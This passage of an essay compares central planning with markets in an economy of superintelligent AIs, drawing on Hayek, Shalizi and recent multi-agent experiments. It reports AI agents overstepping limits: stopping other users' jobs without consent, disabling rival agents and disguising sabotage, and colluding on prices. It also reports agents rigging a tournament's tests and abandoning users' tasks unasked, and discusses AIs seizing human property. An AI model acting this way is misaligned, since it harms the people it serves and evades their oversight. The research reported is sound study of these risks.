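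Communication remains a problem. In the mid-20th century, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams, groups whose members share the same goal but have different information. They studied how each member should act on its own information and which messages are worth the resources needed to send them.

For example, two sites might share a power line that can supply only one of them at a time. Every morning, each site has a 50% chance of having an urgent job, independently of the other. Running a site alone is worth 10 if its job is urgent and 2 if it isn't. If both run, the line fails and they get nothing.

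- **No messages:** the best rule is that the first site always runs, which is worth 6 a day on average.
- **One message:** the first site runs if its job is urgent and otherwise tells the second site to run. This is worth 8 a day, as much as if one mind could see both sites.

The message adds 2 a day in value. If sending it uses up 3, the sites should use the fixed rule, and on some mornings an urgent job will wait while a trivial one runs. This loss occurs even if no site is selfish. The example also supports Hayek's point about how little people need to know, since a single word from the first site works as well as full information.

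A message can arrive too late to be useful, regardless of what it costs to send. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that signals take time to cross even a computer chip, and that rovers on Mars must act on their own because instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive. They expect some decisions to stay local even if AIs make every decision. An AI spread over many stars would have to leave nearly all decisions to its local parts.

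The parts of a decentralized system could still belong to one agent. Hayek's argument requires someone on the spot to make the decision, but it doesn't require that person to own anything or have separate goals. A unified AI could put a copy of itself at each site and send the copies shadow prices, which would decentralize decisions without creating a market order.

### How long a plan takes to compute

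Shalizi estimated how much computing a complete economic plan would take. For the best general methods he knew in 2012, the guaranteed number of steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, the time grows roughly as n to the power of 3.5. A problem 1,000 times as large then takes about 30 billion times as long.

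The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Commercial software could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places, there are 12 billion quantities to choose, and computing one plan would take about 1,000 years on Shalizi's assumption.

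The planner can't save much time by accepting a rougher answer, because the error allowed has only a small effect on the number of steps. Calculating only the prices and letting managers do the rest, as Lange suggested, doesn't help either, because as far as Shalizi knew, finding the best prices was as hard as finding the best plan. Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight needs fuel and a crew however few people are on board, so half a flight isn't a sensible compromise between flying and not flying, and no general method can quickly solve problems with such all-or-nothing choices.

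These figures are from 2012, and better algorithms could change them more than faster machines would. The 1,000-year plan would take one year if computing time grew as n^2.5, and about 17 minutes if it grew only in proportion to n. Shalizi knew of no such method and saw no good reason to expect one. A superintelligent planner would have far more computing power than Soviet planners, but its economy might also contain far more goods, including the work of billions of AIs.

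The economist Paul Cockshott argued that planning is much easier than this. Shalizi replied that Cockshott's method adds up the resources needed for a plan that somebody has already chosen. It assumes a fixed list of outputs and one way of making each, so it leaves out the decisions that Kantorovich's methods were meant to help with.

A planner could also split the economy into parts and have a separate processor plan each one. Shalizi observed that each processor would then resemble a firm, and the lack of coordination between them would resemble the disorder of a market. They could coordinate through prices. He cites a result by Rob Axtell that trade between pairs can approach balanced prices in a time that grows only as n², though the outcome depends on who trades first. So even an AI with one goal might choose something like an internal market because it was quicker to compute. The parts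 would not need owners, and the AI could redraw their boundaries at any time.

Shalizi sees the difficulty as one of scale, not principle. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) hope to show that it is also one of principle. They turn Mises's theory of human action into axioms and derive results such as the law of diminishing marginal utility. A computer proof checker confirms that the axioms are consistent.

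A section on future research contains a sketch of a proof that economic calculation is undecidable. This would mean that no single program could correctly determine, for every possible economy and target, whether some allocation reaches the target. The sketch translates every computer program into an economy and relies on the fact that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will ever finish.

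Even a complete proof would not show that markets plan better. An AI needs good answers for one economy, not correct answers for every possible one, and a market of AIs would face the same limit because it would also run on computers. Komendarczyk and colleagues exempt an omniscient planner, such as a deity that knows everyone's values and the whole future. A superintelligence would not qualify, because it would still be an algorithm running on physical machines.

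### Moving local knowledge to the center

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It can turn unspoken local knowledge into data that a company can copy, and it lets the center process far more of that data. They model a company with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Central ownership allows better coordination, but a manager who owns a café has more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes, because they have something to fall back on if negotiations with headquarters fail.

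If the managers are alike, the model guarantees that central ownership is better when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, N is the number of cafés, K is the number headquarters can track, and α is the share of that value a manager could achieve without headquarters. With 100 cafés and α at 20 percent, λ has to exceed 4.8 if headquarters can track only 25 cafés, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it track all 100.

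The advantage of local ownership in this model comes entirely from bargaining. The parts of a unified AI wouldn't bargain with each other, so their only remaining reason to own anything would be the limit on what the center can keep track of.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies as evidence that technology can centralize decisions. In the 1980s, the company's software scheduled when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Both companies show that a center can use much local knowledge. But they bought their supplies at market prices and could tell from their profits whether the plan was working, so they are weaker evidence about planning a whole economy.

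In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that knowledge can also move outward. Much of the knowledge that makes a franchise work, such as how to market and manage supplies, is at headquarters. With a capable AI, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand as well as a large chain and might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. His point about knowledge matters for whether independent businesses survive, but less for a system that has already merged, since its parts would have no reason to leave.

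Some of those building AI side with Hayek. DBx (2026), on the blog Cafe Hayek, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as writing that central planning fails because useful knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and private, not because planners lack intelligence. DBx adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, takes the other side, holding that AI can embody the knowledge and preferences of many or even all people.

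These claims concern different kinds of knowledge, some harder to centralize than others. Recording what a skilled worker does can make unspoken knowledge easy to copy, and private knowledge is unavailable only if the person who has it has a reason to keep it private. Fleeting knowledge is harder to centralize because it may be out of date by the time it reaches the center. A unified AI could have its local copies act on that knowledge, but it would have to trust them to do so without asking first.

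### A simulated contest between planning and markets

Fernández Salguero's 2026 study compared a planner with two markets in simulated economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner's demand data had an average error of about 3 percent, and it calculated each sector's required output, including what other sectors needed from it. In the ordinary market, firms adjusted their output and prices over ten rounds. The second market, called the "meta-market", had smoother prices and larger emergency supplies. A scoring program combined eleven kinds of failure, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution, into a single loss.

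| | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss in five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Unmet essential demand after a fuel shock | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner won in every economy. A search for disruptions that would make it lose to the meta-market found none, though the search ran for only 18 steps in each of five economies.

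Fernández Salguero warns that the comparison was unfair. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, because the program assigned firms to sectors at random and new firms couldn't enter. The planner could produce in every sector. It also had a rule that raised essential supplies toward 94 percent of demand, and the markets had no equivalent. The program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero and gave it hidden local information, which Hayek said a planner would lack.

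The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether planning beats markets. The planner's speed is also weak evidence against Shalizi. A larger test solved the equations for 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second, but those equations, like Cockshott's, only add up the inputs needed to meet a given list of demands. The study is more useful for listing what a fair test would need, such as firms that can enter empty sectors and a planner that must learn local conditions from reports.

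### Using a market to carry out a plan

A central authority could also decide how well off everyone should be and let a market allocate the goods. Economists' main support for this is the second welfare theorem. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, a competitive market can reach any efficient allocation once someone has redistributed wealth in the right way. An allocation is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the earlier market for peppers and mushrooms, a planner who wanted Alice to have more could transfer some of Bob's wealth to her and then let the two of them trade.

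One condition is that compromises must be possible, which fixed costs can prevent. Another is that every trader has a stable ranking of outcomes. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, considers an AI that has several rankings and switches between them depending on the context. For example, an AI might refuse to trade a chip for a unit of energy in one setting but accept the trade in another. A price at which it keeps its chips in the first setting will lead it to sell them in the second, so the price will not maintain the intended allocation.

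Perrier's remedy is a "welfare selector", a rule for which ranking counts in each context. The rule has to depend on facts that the authorities can check publicly, because otherwise whoever controls the context can also control what the AI appears to want. A merged AI whose priorities shift as its internal bets are settled would need such a rule too, but the merger agreement could supply it.

The selector is one of seven conditions that Perrier proves necessary for the usual argument to work in an economy with superintelligent agents. Two others are that nobody can manipulate a trader's preferences after wealth is transferred and before trading begins, and that the authorities can detect an outcome that only looks like the intended one. The proof covers the standard way of finding supporting prices and doesn't rule out other ways. Perrier also treats switching preferences in AI as a hypothesis.

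If the hypothesis is right, replacing the market with a central plan would not avoid the problem. The planner in the example needed to know that project A was worth 3 and project B was worth 2, but an agent whose ranking changes with the setting has no fixed values for a planner to use.

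## How present AI agents cooperate and trade

Many arguments for a singleton assume that AIs with a common goal can coordinate almost perfectly. Arguments for a market order assume that AIs with different principals can reach good outcomes by dealing with each other. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested versions of both assumptions on language-model agents. These agents aren't superintelligent, their goals come from prompts and training, and most of the tests are small simulations, so the results are better evidence about the next few years than about a distant future.

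### Teams with a common task

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same programming tasks. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, and all nine agents ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

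The agents had to choose between catching sepsis cases and saving money, because no program could do both. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the sick patients and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and about 5 points or less for the other two models.

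Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers often tested only their own part of the program. Some saw that the whole program would miss sick patients but treated this as someone else's job. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for a second task, a news recommender, where these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

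Group chats and mutual code review did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

These teams resemble Dai's imagined company of copies and show that the division of work can change the result even when everyone has the same instructions. But the remedy took little effort, and a unified AI could easily adopt it. The test also measured which of two conflicting goals a team favored, not how well its members worked together.

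Agents with a common goal may also fail to pool what they know. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts known to all four supported the wrong option, and only facts known to a single member supported the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 percent for groups running the other models.

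Large teams do better when they can split a job into nearly independent parts. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual enzymes. They gathered more than 200,000 enzymes, identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. The newspaper mentions no prices or bidding among the agents, but it also doesn't explain how they divided the work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents with a shared database reproducing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

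It is less clear how much such teams gain from talking to each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of them were in places the separate agents had not been told to search. In the areas both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

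Work with many interdependent parts is harder. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference, so a leader doesn't solve every coordination problem.

### One agent per user or one agent for everyone

The closest test of separate agents against a unified one comes from Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*. They compared a coordinator, which is a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has an agent and the agents can communicate. The study used up to five Claude, GPT and Qwen models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement. The scenarios covered four settings:

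- **Computing budget:** 4 to 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight, but their shared budget of tokens is too small for all of them.
- **Software release:** four users each want a correction in the next release, but the testing machines can't check them all in time.
- **Clinic:** urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so the clinic has to move a routine patient for each one.
- **Group purchase:** 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a particular request, such as paying more than an even share.

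The coordinator did better than the teams in every setting. In group purchases, it honored the special request about twice as often. The table gives the results for two Claude models in the other settings, as a percentage of the best possible value or, for the clinic, the percentage of patients booked successfully.

| Setting | Opus 5, one for everyone | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one for everyone | Sonnet 5, one per user |
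|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In one budget scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens but had only 100 million. Each user told only their own agent how important their jobs were, so the agents had to find out from each other which jobs should go first. Many never tried, and as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 percent to 10 percent.

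GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, even though some users' jobs were lost. Total value therefore leaves out losses that matter to the people the agents work for.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader with no jobs of its own. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the coordinator. Users kept their own agents, but a central agent guided the use of the shared budget.

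In the software release, the teams may have lacked only a little information. They ranked just 19 to 49 percent of pairs of corrections correctly by value, while a random order would get about half right. The coordinator ranked 97 to 100 percent correctly. When the researchers gave the agents the order of priority and had a leader drop the last correction, the teams achieved 97 percent of the best possible value, more than the coordinator. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the order. This fits Hayek's argument that separate decision-makers can coordinate well with a small amount of information about what others need.

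Missing information was a smaller part of the problem at the clinic. In scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all of them for 80 percent of the patients the team failed to book. The agents often chose a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. When they were given clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on what they heard, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. This was higher than the coordinator's 84.3 percent, although better instructions might have helped the coordinator too.

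Group purchases failed for another reason. The agent that placed the order nearly always received the special request, but in about a third to a half of the runs it paid without reading it. With a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when the researchers just reran them.

### What a price could have added

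None of the remedies in *Worse Together* let users own part of the budget and sell it. The study therefore compares a planner with a commons, where anyone can take from a shared supply, and does not show how a market would have performed.

Suppose two researchers each have a job in ten parts. On one of the study's scales, the first seven parts are worth 2.6, 2.0, 1.7, 1.05, 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5, and none of the last three is worth more than 0.35. The first researcher's job is three times as important, so each of its parts is worth three times as much. The budget covers ten of the twenty parts. If each researcher owns half the budget and they don't trade, they produce a total value of 32.6.

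At a price of 1.2 per part, the second researcher would sell the first the right to run two parts, giving up 1.85 in value and receiving 2.4. The first researcher pays 2.4 and gains 3.45. Both are better off, and neither needs to know the other's list of values. The total value rises to 34.2, the most this budget can produce.

A market would probably have helped most with the computing budget and the software release, where the agents ignored differences in value. It would not help an agent that never acts or that pays before reading its messages. The users in these scenarios also didn't exaggerate their needs to get a larger share, which gave the coordinator an advantage that a real planner might lack. People have a reason to exaggerate if they know a planner ranks their requests, whereas a buyer who overstates the value of a token may have to pay for it.

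### Agents as traders

Agents can already complete simple trades for people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees for approval. The employees then exchanged the goods. They rated the deals about 4 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

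Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences in a market with a median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

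The employees hardly noticed the difference, giving deals by the two models almost identical fairness ratings (4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku). Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku made. A trade can therefore leave both sides better off and still give most of the gain to whoever has the better agent. If owners can't tell that their agent is weak, they have little reason to replace it, and competition between agents may not correct the problem.

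One agent in *Project Deal* bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had, a harmless example of the misread preferences that Hadfield and Koh warned about. They also raised the larger question of which institutions AI traders will need. That question remains open because *Project Deal* relied on human institutions. The traders were colleagues, and Anthropic arranged the exchange and settled the accounts. The market wasn't especially competitive, and it did not test what happens when an agent or its owner tries to cheat strangers.

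Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which agents acting for consumers and businesses find each other, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Researchers can use it to measure what both sides gain and how easily someone can manipulate the agents, without involving real customers.

### Agents that set prices

Prices guide resources well only if sellers compete. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents, each trying to maximize its own profit, bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them. In standard theory, such sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. Instead, when the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public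 list.

Older pricing software could also learn to charge more than the competitive price. But according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), competitors might exploit it, and it often needed long training. Language models can start from ordinary written instructions, so this obstacle to collusion is disappearing.

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier study in which profit-seeking firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves without communicating. It also describes work by Affonso on online platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Buyers lose in such a case even though the platforms and sellers have made no agreement that a regulator could find.

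Collusion is a problem for the argument that many separate AIs would keep each other in check. The sellers in Anthropic's test had different interests and no shared owner, yet they acted together against their customers. A market of AI agents may therefore need an authority to watch prices as well as one to enforce contracts. Proving wrongdoing would be hard, though, because independent sellers can match public prices without breaking any agreement.

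### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model often make the same choice. When 30 agents in another Anthropic test started work on a game at the same time, 18 independently chose the same name for their version of the code. Similarity can do much more harm when resources are scarce. Agents that had to share a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

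*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested whether giving each agent in a group a different random number would help the group coordinate. Groups of nine agents chose between two resources, and a group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents requested the first and at least two requested the second. With the random numbers, nine of 24 groups using one model completed every job, although the total number of requests for the first resource hardly changed. The numbers helped because otherwise similar agents could use them to choose differently.

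In a market of copies, agents that have identical needs and see the same price may all buy or all wait. Prices work better when the agents' owners have different needs, as in the example of the two researchers. Otherwise the agents need a lottery or someone to assign the resources.

Similar choices don't guarantee cooperation either. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents could communicate and all settled on the same strategy, yet they betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

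Copies of the same model can sabotage each other if their instructions conflict. In each run of an experiment, Anthropic gave three agents on the same model control of one computer program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Agents on every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Because the experiment never mixed models, it doesn't show whether the agents would have treated a different model worse.

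Newer models were better at ending these fights. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, while 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But greater ability doesn't reliably produce better cooperation, at least in this generation of models. Mythos-class models often locked out the other agents before making peace, and Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task.

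In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament to find out which language made the program run best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust. When Rust won, the losing agents handed over the program and gave up the tasks their users had set them. This bargain ended wasteful fighting between agents with different principals, but the agents made it without asking any of their users whether they would accept the result.

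## What each order would leave to humans

In an economy run by superintelligent AIs, people could end up like the users whose tasks were abandoned by the losing Mythos 5 agents. If AIs do nearly every job better and more cheaply, most people will have little to sell, and they will need some protection that doesn't depend on their being useful.

### Humans as retirees

Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak robots that were short, stupid and easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop were willing to accept much more impressive robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Hanson argued that good law matters more than keeping robots weak or giving them the right values.

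Hanson wrote that once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will be like retirees choosing a country to move to. People who have to move abroad want a place where employers need their skills, goods are cheap and the law keeps theft and violence in check, though retirees can worry less about employers. They don't look for a country whose inhabitants are stupid or sickly, or choose one by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. Humans will have few skills to offer the robots, so they will mostly need the robots to respect their property. Their savings should buy a comfortable life in such a rich economy.

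He attached the condition that the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans. A robot that weakened the law to rob a human would then also weaken its own protection.

The comparison also assumes that the retirees have savings to live on, as the human investors in Hanson's em economy do. Someone who owns nothing gains little from property law and would depend on family, charity or tax-funded support.

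### Why the strong might keep the law

Hanson's readers worried that the robots would kill everyone. He replied the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, that workers today could kill all the retirees and take their property, but they don't. Robbing a fairly small group would take a great deal of coordination, and everyone would then fear being next. Retirees would also hear about the plan early, and many other people would suffer from losing them. Hanson therefore wanted artificial minds to work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else.

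But people may also spare retirees out of love. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers which of these restraints would work on AIs that feel no sympathy. Two of them should, because plotters would still risk punishment if anyone exposed them and would still have reason to fear being the next victims.

The second restraint depends on whether the robbery would stop at humans. Suppose robbing all humans would make each AI 1 percent richer but add 2 percentage points to the chance that other AIs later take everything it owns. The robbery wouldn't be worthwhile. But if everyone understood that only humans may be robbed, the added risk might be only 0.1 points, and the robbery would be worthwhile. The line between humans and AIs is an obvious place to stop, so *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends blurring it with many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under one law.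 The number of powerful AIs also matters, because three AIs that together hold half of all power can conspire more easily than millions can.

### AIs that don't need the law

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concluded that trying to preserve human legal institutions would probably be futile, since AIs that could merge would not need law among themselves. He added that even a comfortable retirement for humans would most likely waste an astronomical amount of the future's potential.

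AIs might also outgrow human law without merging. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture announcement, traces the value of law to human limitations. People can process only so much information, tend toward bias and favoritism, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Advanced AIs don't share these limitations, so they may have less reason to value the rule of law. AIs with different goals would still need some way to settle disputes, but humans might be unable to use it. For example, if it resolved every claim in milliseconds, a person would have no time to find a lawyer.

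Yudkowsky had raised a related problem in a comment on his 2008 post *Total Nano Domination*. He imagined several AI projects that develop at the same pace and trade improvements with each other. Humans could not easily use those improvements in their own brains. The AIs might then reach a compromise that suited all of them and consumed the biosphere. Peaceful trade among AIs therefore might not include humans.

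### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some people expect AIs to trade with humans even if AIs are better at everything, based on the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo formalized in 1817. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* explains the theory with a master weaver who leaves yarn winding to an apprentice. The master could wind the yarn better, but doing so would take time away from weaving.

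*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* has an example with a human and an AI:

| | Energy to make a hamburger | Energy to make a cat video |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| **AI** | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The human can make one cat video and exchange it for two hamburgers. Making the video takes 10,000 joules, while making the hamburgers directly would take 20,000. The AI uses 10 joules to make the two hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make. Both gain, although the AI is at least 500 times as efficient at both jobs.

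The gain from trade may still be too small to live on. The AI will never give more than four hamburgers for a video, because it can make one itself with the energy it would use to make four hamburgers. A person who needs six hamburgers to survive while making one video will starve, even though each trade leaves them better off.

The example also assumes that the human already has 10,000 joules. If people have to buy energy in the same market as the AI, the AI can easily outbid them, because it can turn 10,000 joules into 2,000 hamburgers, while a person would use the same energy to make a video worth four hamburgers. People without energy of their own then can't afford the energy they need to work, and those who have some do better by selling it. These owners end up living on property instead of wages, like Hanson's retirees.

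*AGI will not make labor worthless* accepts that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that they will earn enough to eat. It still predicts that wages will probably rise, because people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and rising incomes will increase demand for what people produce. The prediction is plausible while humans own the AIs and spend the profits on things like live music or human nurses, but less so if the AIs own themselves and have no such tastes.

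A trade also has to save more than it takes to arrange. The AI saves only 10 joules by buying the video, so it will make its own if it would use more than that to explain what it wants, wait for a slow human and check the result. People don't hire ants to clean pipes, partly because nobody can explain the job to them. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so explaining might take little energy, but an AI would still have to trust or supervise its human suppliers.

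Yudkowsky points out another limit in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). An AI that collected the rest of the sun's output would give up only about half a billionth of its income by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, but nobody can get him to pay $77 for an Oreo cookie. Even if he would enjoy the cookie that much, he can buy one for less elsewhere.

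### Taking instead of trading

The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. A participant in the discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* notes that it doesn't rule out one side doing even better by killing the other and taking its property. In the hamburger example, the AI gains 10 joules by trading with the human and 10,000 by taking the human's energy.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that Ricardo's law did not guarantee that Native Americans would keep their land, since their labor was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. European colonists traded with Native Americans, for example in furs, and still took most of their land.

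An AI that could take everything might hold back out of self-interest, though. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that cares nothing for humans but wants the zinc they produce. If it takes all the zinc this year, people will have less reason to produce any next year. It therefore does better by taking a regular share, like a tax, if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

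Here S is what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s is what it can take in each later year, T is the yearly tax, and δ is how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI taxes rather than taking everything if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they can live indefinitely.

Humans do somewhat better in the model when there are several rival AIs, because people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, whereas people taxed by a single AI can't leave. In the bleakest case, where the AI has only one chance to take anything, humans can produce just enough for themselves and offer to make more only if the AI pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is impatient.

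This is encouraging only if the AI needs human workers. Suppose it can make 60 units a year from the same land and machines without those workers. If it takes everything, it gets 100 units at once and 60 every year after that, which is better than a tax of 40 however patient it is. Thompson suggests that even if an AI needs nothing from humans, they might pay it to limit its pollution, but they would need to have something it wanted.

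### A market where AIs buy nothing from humans

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a more pessimistic result about trade without assuming any theft. In their model, each agent is a person, an AI or a group that acts together. Each agent chooses what fraction of its money to spend on each supplier, including itself, and keeps those fractions fixed. It chooses them to get the most benefit in the long run, which depends on both how much money it will have and what each dollar buys. A dollar an agent spends on a given supplier always brings it the same benefit, and the total amount of money never changes.

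Suppose two agents spend everything on each other. In the long run, each has half the money. If one starts buying only from itself while the other keeps buying from it, the first agent eventually gets all the money. Trading is therefore worthwhile for an agent only if the other's goods bring at least twice the benefit per dollar of its own. If they are 90 percent better, neither agent buys anything from the other.

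A larger version has two AIs and two humans, and every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs never buy from the humans, because they get more by buying from each other. If the humans bought from the AIs, they would never earn the money back and would eventually run out. In every equilibrium of this version, the two groups don't trade, and the humans get no economic benefit from the AIs.

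The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the benefit per dollar is fixed, which rules out the price changes that make comparative advantage work. In a real market, if humans were running out of money, the prices of their goods would fall, perhaps until an AI found something worth buying. Agents in the model also care only about the distant future, while a real person might sensibly spend all their savings on an AI's cure for a fatal disease.

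The humans in the model at least keep their own economy. That would not help them if the AIs could outbid them for the land and energy it needs, a possibility the model does not include.

### The orangutan objection

One online critic of *Gaming the Future* pointed out that voluntary exchange has been good for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans have abilities that people lack, but they contribute almost nothing to human society, and people have taken much of their forest. The critic expects humans to be in the same position among superintelligent AIs, even if the AIs are open and cooperative with each other.

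The Foresight Institute chapter gives a partial answer. It argues that humans are cruel to animals because there is no voluntary framework for dealings between species. Orangutans had no say in human law, but humans can set boundaries for AIs while still building them. The chapter also expresses the hope that people will use AI and biotechnology to strengthen their own position, perhaps by combining with AIs, and that more advanced AIs will still gain from specializing and trading with them.

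The head start is the best part of this answer, because no other species has written the rules for its successors. But the rules will protect people only while somebody enforces them. The critic also doubts that combining with AIs would make humans useful for long, since the best chess player is no longer a human-AI team.

The critic's second objection applies even if humans keep their rights. People make systematic mistakes, and a much smarter trader could exploit them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the people with the weaker agent got worse prices and hardly noticed. A person might willingly accept a week of entertainment in exchange for a share of an AI company that would have supported their family for centuries.

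The critic argues that finding out which trades are really good for people would require solving much of the problem of giving AIs human values, which voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid. That may be too strong, since consumer law already bans fraud and gives buyers time to change their minds without a full theory of what is good for them. A trust that pays its owner an income but can't be sold would prevent the worst mistake in the example. Such rules would offer less protection against a superintelligent trader that could look for mistakes nobody had thought to ban.

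### Losing influence in a working market

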